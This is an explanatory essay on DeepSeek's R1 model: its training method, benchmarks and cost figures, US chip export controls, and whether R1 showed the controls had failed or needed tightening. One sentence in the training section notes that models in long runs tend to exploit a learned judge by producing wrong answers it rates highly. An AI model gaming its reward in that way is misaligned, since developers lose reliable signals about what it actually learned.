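# The DeepSeek R1 release as a test of hawkish and cooperative predictions about AI and China

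## What DeepSeek released in January 2025

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It came close to o1, the leading American model of its kind, on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. The United States had been restricting sales of AI chips to Chinese companies for more than two years, so the release set off an argument about whether the restrictions had failed, whether they should go further, and whether the two countries should be competing over AI at all. People worried about the safety of advanced AI took every side, but they all started from the same few facts about how DeepSeek made R1, how well it performed, what it cost and which chips it needed.

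Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023, and his hedge fund, High-Flyer, owns and funds it. R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI released the first model of this type, o1, as a preview in September 2024 and in full that December, and kept it on its own servers.

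DeepSeek published R1 with open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run or modify the model. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1". It released the code and weights under the MIT License, which permits almost any use, including commercial use, but did not publish the training data. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can withdraw them. By September 2025, users had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

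DeepSeek also ran the model as a paid service. VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* listed launch prices of $0.55 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $2.19 per million output tokens, against $15 and $60 for o1. Customers therefore paid about 27 times as much per token for o1, though price is a business decision and doesn't reveal what R1 cost to build or run.

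### How DeepSeek made R1

Work on R1 began with DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which saves computation. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text and takes most of the compute, the computing power that AI chips supply. This stage produced V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek built R1.

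Developers usually begin by showing a pretrained model worked examples written by people. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the DeepSeek team skipped that step and went straight to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. For a mathematics problem, the program compared the final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it ran the model's code against test cases. To a lesser extent, the scoring also required the model to put its reasoning in a marked section before the answer, but it did not cover how the model should reason.

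For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training procedure graded each attempt against the other 15:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, with a right answer scored as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then shifts the model towards what it did in the right attempts, with limits on how much it can change at once. A question that all 16 attempts get right, or all get wrong, contributes nothing, because every attempt has the same score. With 32 questions per step and 10,400 steps, the full run includes about 5.3 million attempts.

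This stage produced an experimental model, R1-Zero. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and more and more of them included checks or revisions of earlier steps, although the team had not supplied examples of such checking. The team also avoided using a second neural network to judge reasoning, because in long training runs models tend to find incorrect answers that such a judge rates highly.

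R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through its reasoning. To make a usable product, Guo and colleagues went back to V3-Base and trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning again. Next they had the model generate many answers and trained on the good ones, together with ordinary material such as writing tasks. A last round of reinforcement learning rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness as well as correct answers. These stages improved mathematics only slightly, and the final R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, two points above R1-Zero. They had a much larger effect on AlpacaEval 2.0, which estimates how often a reader would prefer the model's answer, raising the score from 24.7 to 87.6. The reasoning ability came almost entirely from a strong base model and a large supply of checkable problems. Neither was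 secret or unique to China, and other developers could copy the method after the paper came out.

DeepSeek also released six small models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It trained open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that its own larger models had produced. The license lets anyone train other models on R1's outputs in the same way. A company can also distill a competitor's model without permission, and DeepSeek was soon accused of doing this with o1 to make R1.

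### R1 against o1

*Nature* published the paper's peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September 2025. Its supplement contains DeepSeek's full comparison of R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. Comparing R1's scores with V3's shows how much the reasoning training added.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
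| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics, % correct) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems, % correct) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces (contest programming, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, % correct) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing, % correct) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions, % correct) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

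"On par" is a fair description for contest mathematics and contest programming. AIME 2024 has only thirty problems, so the 0.6-point gap amounts to less than one problem. The description is less fair for science questions, where R1 trailed by four points, code editing, where it trailed by eight, and plain factual recall, where it trailed by seventeen. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems had improved V3's factual recall only a little.

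DeepSeek tested R1 itself but copied o1's scores from official reports, because access to OpenAI's service from mainland China is difficult. The two models may therefore not have been tested under the same conditions. DeepSeek also acknowledged that its filter for removing test questions from the training data could miss reworded copies, and that the training data might include tests published before 2024. These weaknesses do not overturn the basic finding that a Chinese company had come near the best published American results on reasoning about four months after OpenAI first showed the technique.

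### The $6 million figure

Much of the shock came from claims by the press and commentators that DeepSeek had built R1 for about $6 million, when American companies were spending billions on data centres. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published a month before R1, is the source of that figure, which is the cost of one training run of V3.

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and counted the hours, where one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU hours, so 14.8 trillion took 2.664 million. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000, and the final tuning 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

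2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000 = 2,788,000 GPU hours

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

The hours are plausible. In *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, recalculated the pretraining part from the cluster's speed and the quantity of text, and got the same 2.66 million hours and about $5.3 million. The $2 hourly rate is an assumption, and the total cost scales with it. At $3 an hour, the full run would cost $8.4 million.

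The figure's omissions matter more. It uses an hourly rent, so it excludes the price of buying 2,048 chips and the building to house them, which a company must pay before it can train anything. DeepSeek stated in the same paragraph that the sum excluded earlier research and trial experiments on designs, methods and data, so any failed runs are left out. The sum also excludes salaries, and it doesn't measure the company's total resources. A claim that circulated that January put DeepSeek's stock at 50,000 chips, about 24 times the cluster in this calculation.

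The figure also leaves out R1. Epoch AI complained that the public discussion kept confusing V3's pretraining with the later reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did not publish the cost of the reinforcement learning stage until September 2025, in the *Nature* supplement. R1-Zero ran on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU hours. R1 ran on the same chips for about 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU hours. Preparing training examples took another 5,000. At $2 an hour, the total of 147,000 GPU hours comes to $294,000. DeepSeek also ran preliminary trials on a smaller model with older A100 chips, but did not give a cost for them. CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* noted that this was the company's first estimate for R1. The headline could cause a similar confusion, because R1 was built on V3 and the $294,000 does not include V3's training.

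Together, the two runs come to about $5.9 million. So "$6 million" is roughly right as the rental value of the final training runs, but far too low as the cost of creating R1 or of running DeepSeek. It is fair to compare it with the cost of a single American training run, but many people that January compared it with an American company's yearly spending on chips and buildings. It may be more surprising that the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into a rival of o1 used about one-nineteenth as many chip-hours as training V3 itself.

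### American chip controls up to January 2025

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, made the H800 because of US export controls. These rules bar the sale to China of advanced AI chips, and of the tools and memory needed to make them, or require a licence for it. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) recounts that in August 2022 the Biden administration privately told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell China its A100 chip or the faster H100 that followed. Four sets of rules came after that before R1 was released.

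- October 2022. The Commerce Department barred chips that combined high computing performance with fast links to other chips, which covered the A100 and H100. Fast links matter because training spreads one model over thousands of chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the originals' power but stayed under the rule's limit of 600 gigabytes per second on the links, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank, explains. Selling them to China was legal.
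- October 2023. The department closed that opening and barred the A800 and H800 too, as Caixin Global's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) records. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip around the limit again, "I’m going to control it the very next day." Nvidia did design another, the H20, which has much less computing power than the H100 but plenty of fast memory. It stayed legal.
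- December 2024. The department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and so made it harder for China to build chips of its own. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* sets out the change. By this time the existing rules also covered Blackwell, Nvidia's successor to the Hopper generation of chips, to which the H100, H800 and H20 belong. The H20 was still on sale.
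- January 2025. A week before R1's release, the outgoing administration issued the AI diffusion rule. It capped the number of advanced chips that most other countries could import, partly to stop them from reaching China by way of third countries, and it exempted a group of close allies. Companies had until May to comply. The rule kept the existing bans on China in place and left the H20 alone.

DeepSeek therefore trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China for part of 2023 but not afterwards. *The H20 Problem*, a case for tighter controls by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, puts that period at nearly seven months. The ban on H800 sales was about fifteen months old when R1 appeared, and it did not affect chips already installed.

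### The reaction

For a week the release was mostly news among specialists. By 27 January DeepSeek's chatbot had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. That day, investors sold technology shares heavily. AFP, in Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), reported at midday that Nvidia had fallen by more than 15% and lost over $500 billion in market value. By the close it had fallen 17% and lost close to $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company in US history, according to NBC DFW. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, which build or run data centres that use Nvidia chips, each fell by at least 8.7%.

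Investors reasoned that companies would buy fewer chips if a model this good needed so few. The sell-off is weak evidence about DeepSeek. The V3 cost figure had been public for a month and R1 for a week, so only the number of people who had heard of them changed on 27 January.

The Institute for Progress reports that some people in Washington called the release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that convinced many Americans they were falling behind in technology and led to a surge of government spending on science. The phrase is an example of race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between two countries in which finishing first decides the outcome. It also suggests that the right response to a rival's success is to speed up.

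### Two positions on AI and China

The hawkish position is that AI safety and security require the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China, chiefly by denying it advanced chips. Hawks expect very capable AI to bring military and economic power, and they would rather democracies held that power than the Chinese Communist Party. Those who come to this position from AI safety add that a developer can slow down and test its systems only if it has a comfortable lead. Hawks focus on chips because the most advanced ones depend on American designs and on machines that only a few allied countries make. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, gave the official version of this position in September 2022. He argued that staying "a couple of generations ahead" of China in technologies such as semiconductors was no longer enough, and that the United States should seek as large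 a lead as possible.

The cooperative position is that trying to win an AI race is itself a main danger, and that safety needs restraint and agreement between the United States and China. Its supporters argue that a government that believes it is racing will treat testing and caution as delays, and that its efforts to get ahead will confirm the other side's fears. In their view, if nobody yet knows how to control a very capable system, it matters less which country builds one first, and a lead helps little unless the leader is willing to use the extra time to be careful. They also point out that the two governments share an interest in avoiding accidents and keeping dangerous tools from terrorists. Supporters disagree among themselves about how far an agreement could go and how either side would check that the other was keeping it.

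Someone who opposes an AI race might still support chip controls, either because fewer chips in the world would mean slower progress and more time for safety research, or because the controls could be traded away in a negotiation. Unlike most hawks, they would want American companies to slow down too. Someone else might want the United States to win but oppose the controls because they think China will build its own chips faster if it cannot buy American ones.

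## The reading that export controls had failed

Some analysts concluded within days that R1 had discredited the American chip controls. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, published on 29 January 2025 by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued that controls meant to slow China's progress in AI "may actually be accelerating" it, because "scarcity fosters innovation." American companies assumed that more computing power always produced better models, and Amazon and Meta were therefore spending billions of dollars on data centres. Engineers with that many chips have little reason to economise. DeepSeek's engineers could not get an unlimited supply of the best chips, so they looked for ways to train a strong model with less computing power.

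Brookings also repeated two older complaints: smugglers ran a busy black market in banned chips, and Chinese companies could use chips in other countries without owning them. Better enforcement might fix both problems, but it would not answer the scarcity argument, because a tighter ban would only give Chinese engineers a stronger reason to economise. Brookings expected China to make its own leading-edge chips eventually, which would give it plentiful computing power on top of the efficient methods it had developed under scarcity. Meanwhile, American companies would lose sales around the world for little gain in American leadership. Brookings shared the hawks' aim of keeping the United States ahead, but thought that investment at home and light regulation would do more to achieve it than obstructing a rival. It said its case depended on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate.

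In *DeepSeek*, Froman (2025) gathered reactions from fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, which he heads. Some of them reasoned along the same lines. Sebastian Elbaum thought limited hardware had probably driven some of DeepSeek's gains. Kat Duffy worried that American pressure would make China the leading supplier of cheap, energy-saving AI, which most countries would find more useful than the largest possible model. Rush Doshi thought it was too early to loosen the controls, and he summarised his opponents' view as "AI is a commodity without a moat", meaning no developer can keep a lasting advantage.

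### The argument from diffusion

A Chinese engineer reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. He was responding to an essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, defended the controls. After the rebuttal had circulated widely in China, Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* printed it in full without naming the engineer.

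He thought any team with enough money and engineering skill could have reached R1's level in 2024 or 2025 by cutting costs, building a larger model and adding reinforcement learning. In his view, DeepSeek had pushed existing tools to their limits but had not invented new mathematics or a new kind of model. He also thought DeepSeek could have built R1-Zero without access to OpenAI's data, because published papers and open-source code spread the methods to everyone. He compared AI to energy and cloud computing, which gradually become infrastructure everywhere, and contrasted it with nuclear weapons, which he thought one country could stop another from developing. He conceded that export controls made good chips harder to get and might delay some Chinese breakthroughs, but he did not think they could decide the outcome.

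This argument is hard to reconcile with the one from Brookings, because if any well-funded team would have arrived at R1, DeepSeek did not need a chip shortage to get there. The engineer's argument implies that the controls were futile, while the Brookings argument implies that they were counterproductive. Anyone who uses both has to say which of DeepSeek's methods would have appeared without the shortage.

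His concession about delays also gives the hawkish view some support. Michael Horowitz, another of the fellows in Froman's collection, described export controls as a way to "buy you time". A year or two matters a great deal to someone who expects decisive advances within a few years, even if it may matter little in the history of a technology. The engineer is also more convincing about knowledge than about hardware, because anyone can read the R1 paper, but a team applying its methods on a much larger scale still needs the chips.

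### How DeepSeek economised

The mechanism behind the scarcity argument is slower communication between chips. The chips that train a model must constantly exchange intermediate results, and a chip that is waiting for data does no useful work, so slower links can waste much of a cluster's computing power. DeepSeek's cluster consisted of servers with eight H800s each. Nvidia's NVLink connects the chips inside a server, and a slower network, InfiniBand, connects the servers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers on their hardware, explains that Nvidia cut the NVLink speed in the H800 from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

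DeepSeek saved computation with a design called mixture of experts. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small networks (the experts) plus one that every token uses. For each token, the model scores the 256 experts and uses the eight with the highest scores, so V3 uses only about 5.5% of its parameters for each token. Training it takes about a tenth as much computation per token as training Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that uses all its parameters for every token.

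The experts are on different chips, however, so every token's data has to travel to its experts and back. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, this communication took about as long as the computation. Chips that did one and then the other would have spent about half their time waiting. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that has the chips compute on one piece of training while the data for another is in transit. As a result, nearly all of the communication happened while the chips were computing.

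DeepSeek also reduced the traffic between servers. It spread each layer's experts over eight servers but allowed each token to use experts on at most four of them. A token's data crosses the network once for each server it uses, then travels over NVLink to the right chips inside, so it makes at most four crossings instead of a possible eight. To manage this communication, the engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, about 15%, and wrote some of the instructions in PTX, a low-level language that gives programmers finer control than Nvidia's usual tools.

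DeepSeek also reduced the computing time needed to train V3 by doing most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. This also halved the data sent to the experts for each token. The risk is rounding error, because eight bits can represent only 256 different values. If one number in a large group is unusually big, the rest lose most of their precision. DeepSeek therefore rescaled the numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the data passing through the model, and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

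The last method saves memory. When a language model writes, it refers back to all the earlier tokens, and it stores two lists of numbers for each of them, a key and a value, so that it need not calculate them again. This store is the attention cache, and it grows with every token, which is a particular problem for reasoning models because they write so much. V3 has 128 attention heads, which look back at the text in parallel, and each would normally need 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value. DeepSeek's version, multi-head latent attention, keeps one short summary from which the model can rebuild them all:

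ordinary cache: 128 heads × (128 + 128) = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer

compressed cache: 512 for the summary + 64 for position = 576 numbers per token in each layer

With 61 layers and two bytes per number, the compressed cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, while the ordinary one would take about 4 megabytes. Few developers now use the ordinary version, though. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are a fairer comparison because they also save memory, by letting several heads share keys and values. The table gives Zhao and colleagues' figures for all three models.

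| Model | Parameters used per token | Training computation per token (billion operations) | Attention cache per token (kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion of 671 billion | 250 | 70 |
| Qwen 72B | all 72 billion | 394 | 328 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | all 405 billion | 2,448 | 516 |

### Whether scarcity caused the innovation

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made the strongest version of the causal claim. He wrote that V3's design decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800" (quoted in Willison 2025). He thought that with H100s, DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and far fewer optimisations. As an example, he cited the processing units that DeepSeek had set aside for communication.

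He was right about part of the design. Tensor parallelism, a common technique, splits a single layer's calculations among several chips and needs very fast links between them. Zhao and colleagues state that they avoided it in training because the H800's NVLink was too slow. A team with H100s would have had less reason to avoid it.

Most of the other methods would be useful on any chip. The V3 report compares its mixture of experts with GShard, a design from 2021, the year before the first controls. Eight-bit arithmetic has the same advantages on an H100 as on an H800, and Nvidia's software already supported it. Even the four-server limit is only loosely connected to the controls, since it reduces traffic between servers, whereas Nvidia had slowed the links inside them. A company with plenty of chips could use all these savings to train a bigger model.

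Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave his own account in a July 2024 interview, six months before R1. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published a translation titled *Deepseek*. Some of the interview supports the scarcity argument. Liang said that DeepSeek studied new model structures to get stronger models out of "limited resources", and he denied that more investment automatically meant more innovation. But he said latent attention began when a young researcher looked at how attention methods were evolving and thought of an alternative, which a team then spent months making work. He did not describe it as a response to the chip rules. He also said that anyone at DeepSeek could use the training cluster without asking permission, which suggests that the company was not rationing every chip.

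Liang's comments in the same interview suggest that the link between scarcity and efficiency is not simple. He estimated that the best Chinese developers might need four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result, because their model designs were weaker and they used data less efficiently. Chinese companies had been under chip controls for almost two years by then. His interviewer added that most of them copied the structure of Llama. The controls applied to all of them, and few produced anything like V3, so DeepSeek's staff and research culture must explain at least part of the difference.

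Amodei offered that explanation in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He praised DeepSeek's work on the attention cache and mixture of experts, but wrote that the controls "were not the main factor causing them to 'innovate'". He credited talented engineers, and argued that DeepSeek had not been much shorter of resources than its American competitors. He based this on the report that DeepSeek owned 50,000 Hopper chips, which he guessed was a half to a third of what the major American companies had. He admitted that the report might be wrong, and as the head of a competing company he had an interest in the answer. He also argued, regardless of the number of chips, that American developers regularly found efficiency gains too and put the savings into training better models.

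But if DeepSeek was not short of chips, R1 can't show much about what a shortage does. A separate ChinaTalk article made a similar point, arguing that H800s performed about as well as H100s for the kind of work DeepSeek did. That may be partly because DeepSeek had designed its software around the H800's slow links. Either way, DeepSeek's results with a chip it could buy legally are a weak test of what a strict ban would do.

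Even if scarcity inspired several of the methods, the controls may not have helped China, because they also took chips away. If a shortage leads a company to double what it gets from each chip but leaves it with a quarter of the chips, it has half the effective computing power it would otherwise have. The controls would have sped China up only if the gain in efficiency outweighed the loss of hardware, and nobody in January 2025 had measured either. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could apply them to their much larger clusters.

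DeepSeek's engineers thought they could use more and better hardware. Zhao and colleagues describe a network design that could connect 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek installed just over 2,000, which they attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints". They also estimate how fast V3 could write for a single user if communication were the only limit: 67 tokens per second over DeepSeek's InfiniBand network, and about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell system that links 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second. The second figure is purely theoretical, but it shows how much speed the engineers thought they were missing even after their optimisations.

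Liang was the person best placed to say whether the chip shortage had done DeepSeek good, and he evidently wanted it to end. In 2024 he told an interviewer that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He apparently still thought so two years later. In July 2026, Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reported on the minutes of an investor meeting in which Liang blamed computing power for every difference between China and the US in AI. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes.

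### What should follow if the controls had failed

If this reading is right, Chinese models should catch up with American ones despite the controls. Brookings's argument also implies that they will catch up faster than they would have with free access to chips, but nobody can observe that alternative. The engineer allowed for delays and set no date, so a gap that lasted a year or two would not refute him. Both Brookings and the engineer would find it hard to explain a gap that kept widening as American companies installed more chips.

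China's own chips should also mature faster. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, claimed in May 2025 that this was already happening because the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to speed up their work (AFP, *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*, 2025). The next month Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, said that open-source design and better ways of packaging chips together would let China shrug off the controls (Lim, *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*, 2025). Both men had a commercial interest, since their companies sold chips. Amodei, by contrast, expected that Chinese chips would not compete with American ones "any time soon".

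Efficient models could help here because weaker chips can run them more easily. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) assessed how well DeepSeek's models suited a Huawei system and noted that latent attention shrinks the cache by up to 93.3%. However, progress in Chinese chips alone would not confirm the prediction, since China might have built up its chip industry even without US export controls.

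Finally, if this reading is right, American companies should lose the Chinese market and get no lasting lead in return. Huang put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at nearly 95% when Joe Biden took office and 50% in May 2025. Axios (2025) reported his view that this loss was the controls' biggest effect. By October he was putting the share at zero, according to *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025). These figures come from an interested party, and they bear only on the loss of the market. Any effective ban on sales reduces sales, and hawks accept that loss. They disagree with Brookings about whether the United States gets a lasting lead in return.

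## The reading that controls must be tightened

Dario Amodei thought R1 had made it more urgent to protect America's lead. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January 2025, the same day as Brookings's article, he called the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He accepted that DeepSeek had made real engineering advances but denied that V3's low cost was a surprise. He also argued that cheaper training makes advanced chips more valuable.

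### Why cheaper training could mean more chips

Amodei began with scaling, the fairly smooth improvement in models as companies spend more on training. In his invented example, if a model that costs $1 million to train can solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model might solve 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

Meanwhile, engineers keep finding ways to get the same result for less. If a new method doubles efficiency, the 40% model costs $5 million and the 60% model $50 million. Amodei wrote that every leading company often finds efficiency gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes about 2 times, and occasionally about 10 times. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year, and by 2025 he guessed the factor was about 4.

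Amodei expected companies to put all of the savings into better models rather than keep them, because a more capable model is worth so much, and he found the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling". Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang wrote in ChinaTalk that the same advance has two effects. It gives small companies access to abilities that only large ones had before (the "access effect"), and it lets companies with large clusters build even better models (the "performance effect"). They were glad that DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,000 H800s rather than 200,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

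The history of computers partly supports this idea. According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, the cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. As computing got cheaper, spending on computers rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, but the share did not keep rising.

The last part of Amodei's explanation was the new kind of training. Until 2023, companies had mainly scaled up pretraining. In 2024 they added reinforcement learning for reasoning, and because they had spent so little on it, raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. For a short time, any company with a strong pretrained model could afford to make a good reasoning model. Amodei guessed that turning V3 into R1 had been very cheap, and DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 supported his guess.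 *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed out that Google had also released a reasoning model, a month before R1 and at a lower price, though Google published only three test results. Amodei expected this period of low spending to end quickly, as companies raised their reinforcement learning budgets to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

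### Whether V3 was on trend

Amodei compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. By his estimate, a year of normal progress would cut the cost of training a model of their quality to a quarter. He also judged V3 to be weaker by a factor of two, meaning that an American company could have matched it for half of what the company had spent on its own model.

4 (a year of falling costs) × 2 (a weaker model) = 8

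V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier. Given DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million, that implies about $45 million for the American models. Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions, which is consistent with that estimate, and he concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best".

Both factors are rough. By Amodei's own dates, DeepSeek trained V3 seven to ten months after Anthropic trained Sonnet, not a full year. Costs that fall fourfold a year would fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time, so the expected saving would be a factor of 4.5 to 6.3 instead of eight. V3 would then be on trend if Sonnet cost between $25 million and $35 million, and ahead of it if Sonnet cost more. The factor of two for quality disappears if V3 is compared with GPT-4o, which Patel and colleagues agreed it outperformed. An eightfold saving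 would then be twice what a year's progress predicts, putting DeepSeek about six months ahead of the trend.

Each of these corrections changes the answer by a factor of about two. The popular comparison of $6 million to billions implied that DeepSeek had cut costs by a factor of hundreds, so Amodei's main point still holds. Epoch AI, which does not compete with DeepSeek, also guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency.

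It is easy to call a result "on trend" after seeing it, but the general trend was already on record. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of ability fell about threefold a year, as described in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). With Amodei's allowance for quality, that rate gives a sixfold saving after a year, which accounts for most of what he was explaining. MIRI's own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is far higher, at 16 to 60 times a year. That rate would make V3 look unremarkable, but the period includes V3's release, so the estimate can't show what people should have expected beforehand.

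Amodei had not applied the trend to China in his public case for the controls. On 6 January 2025, between the releases of V3 and R1, he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* in the Wall Street Journal (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025). The op-ed did not mention DeepSeek by name or discuss falling costs. They wrote that the controls "appear to have been effective", citing the head of a leading Chinese AI company, almost certainly Liang Wenfeng, who had called the chip embargo his main obstacle. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had noticed V3 when it came out, but the op-ed gave readers no reason to expect a cheap Chinese model close to the best American ones.

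Others did discuss V3's price before R1 appeared. Around the end of December, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and would later criticise Amodei's essay, noted in *DeepSeek v3* that using V3 cost about the same as using Google's Gemini Flash. That comparison supports Amodei, because it means an American company was already selling a model about as cheaply, though a model's price doesn't show what it cost to train. People had not expected the company behind V3 to be Chinese. Amodei conceded that this was the first time a Chinese company had reached the next point on the cost curve before anyone else, and he called that "geopolitically significant".

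The op-ed also shows that Amodei wanted tighter controls before R1 was released. At the start of January he cited DeepSeek's difficulties as evidence that the controls worked, and by the end of the month he was citing its success as a reason to strengthen them. Both claims can be true, but supporters of tighter controls would have recommended them whether DeepSeek struggled or succeeded, so R1 can't have been much of a test of that policy.

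### Fifty thousand chips or millions

Amodei's policy argument depends on how many chips China can get. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, which leaves about 30,000 H20s. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed any of this, and people repeated the claim about the chips in different forms. Amodei had told interviewers that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, but corrected himself in the essay. Heim and Huang wrote that it had 50,000 H800s.

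The mix makes a large difference. An H800 computes as fast as an H100, but an H20 is 6.7 times slower, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Heim and Ashley Lin of the RAND research institute. In raw computing power, DeepSeek's chips would come to:

10,000 H100s + 10,000 H800s + (30,000 H20s ÷ 6.7) ≈ 24,500 H100s

Amodei guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. If he was right and theirs were all H100s, they had four to six times its computing power. That weakens his claim that DeepSeek's resources were not much smaller than theirs, although the gap would be smaller for running models, which the H20 does well. It also suggests that the controls had already limited DeepSeek's computing power, since most of its chips were slower ones that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls.

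Amodei argued that even a well-enforced ban would let some chips through. Fifty thousand Hopper chips cost about $1 billion, and smugglers can hide a trade of that size. A million chips would cost $20 billion at the same price. He thought even $10 billion of trade would be hard to hide, and a million chips might also be physically difficult to smuggle. The controls could therefore keep millions of chips out of China even if they failed to keep 50,000 from DeepSeek.

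Amodei thought the larger number would soon matter. He expected that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips by then. If Chinese companies had them too, the world would be "bipolar", with very capable AI in both countries. He expected China to put more of its talent and money into military uses, and to add AI to an already large industrial base, so it might become dominant even if the two countries' models were equal. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while. The United States and its allies might then make a temporary lead last, because AI systems could help build better ones.

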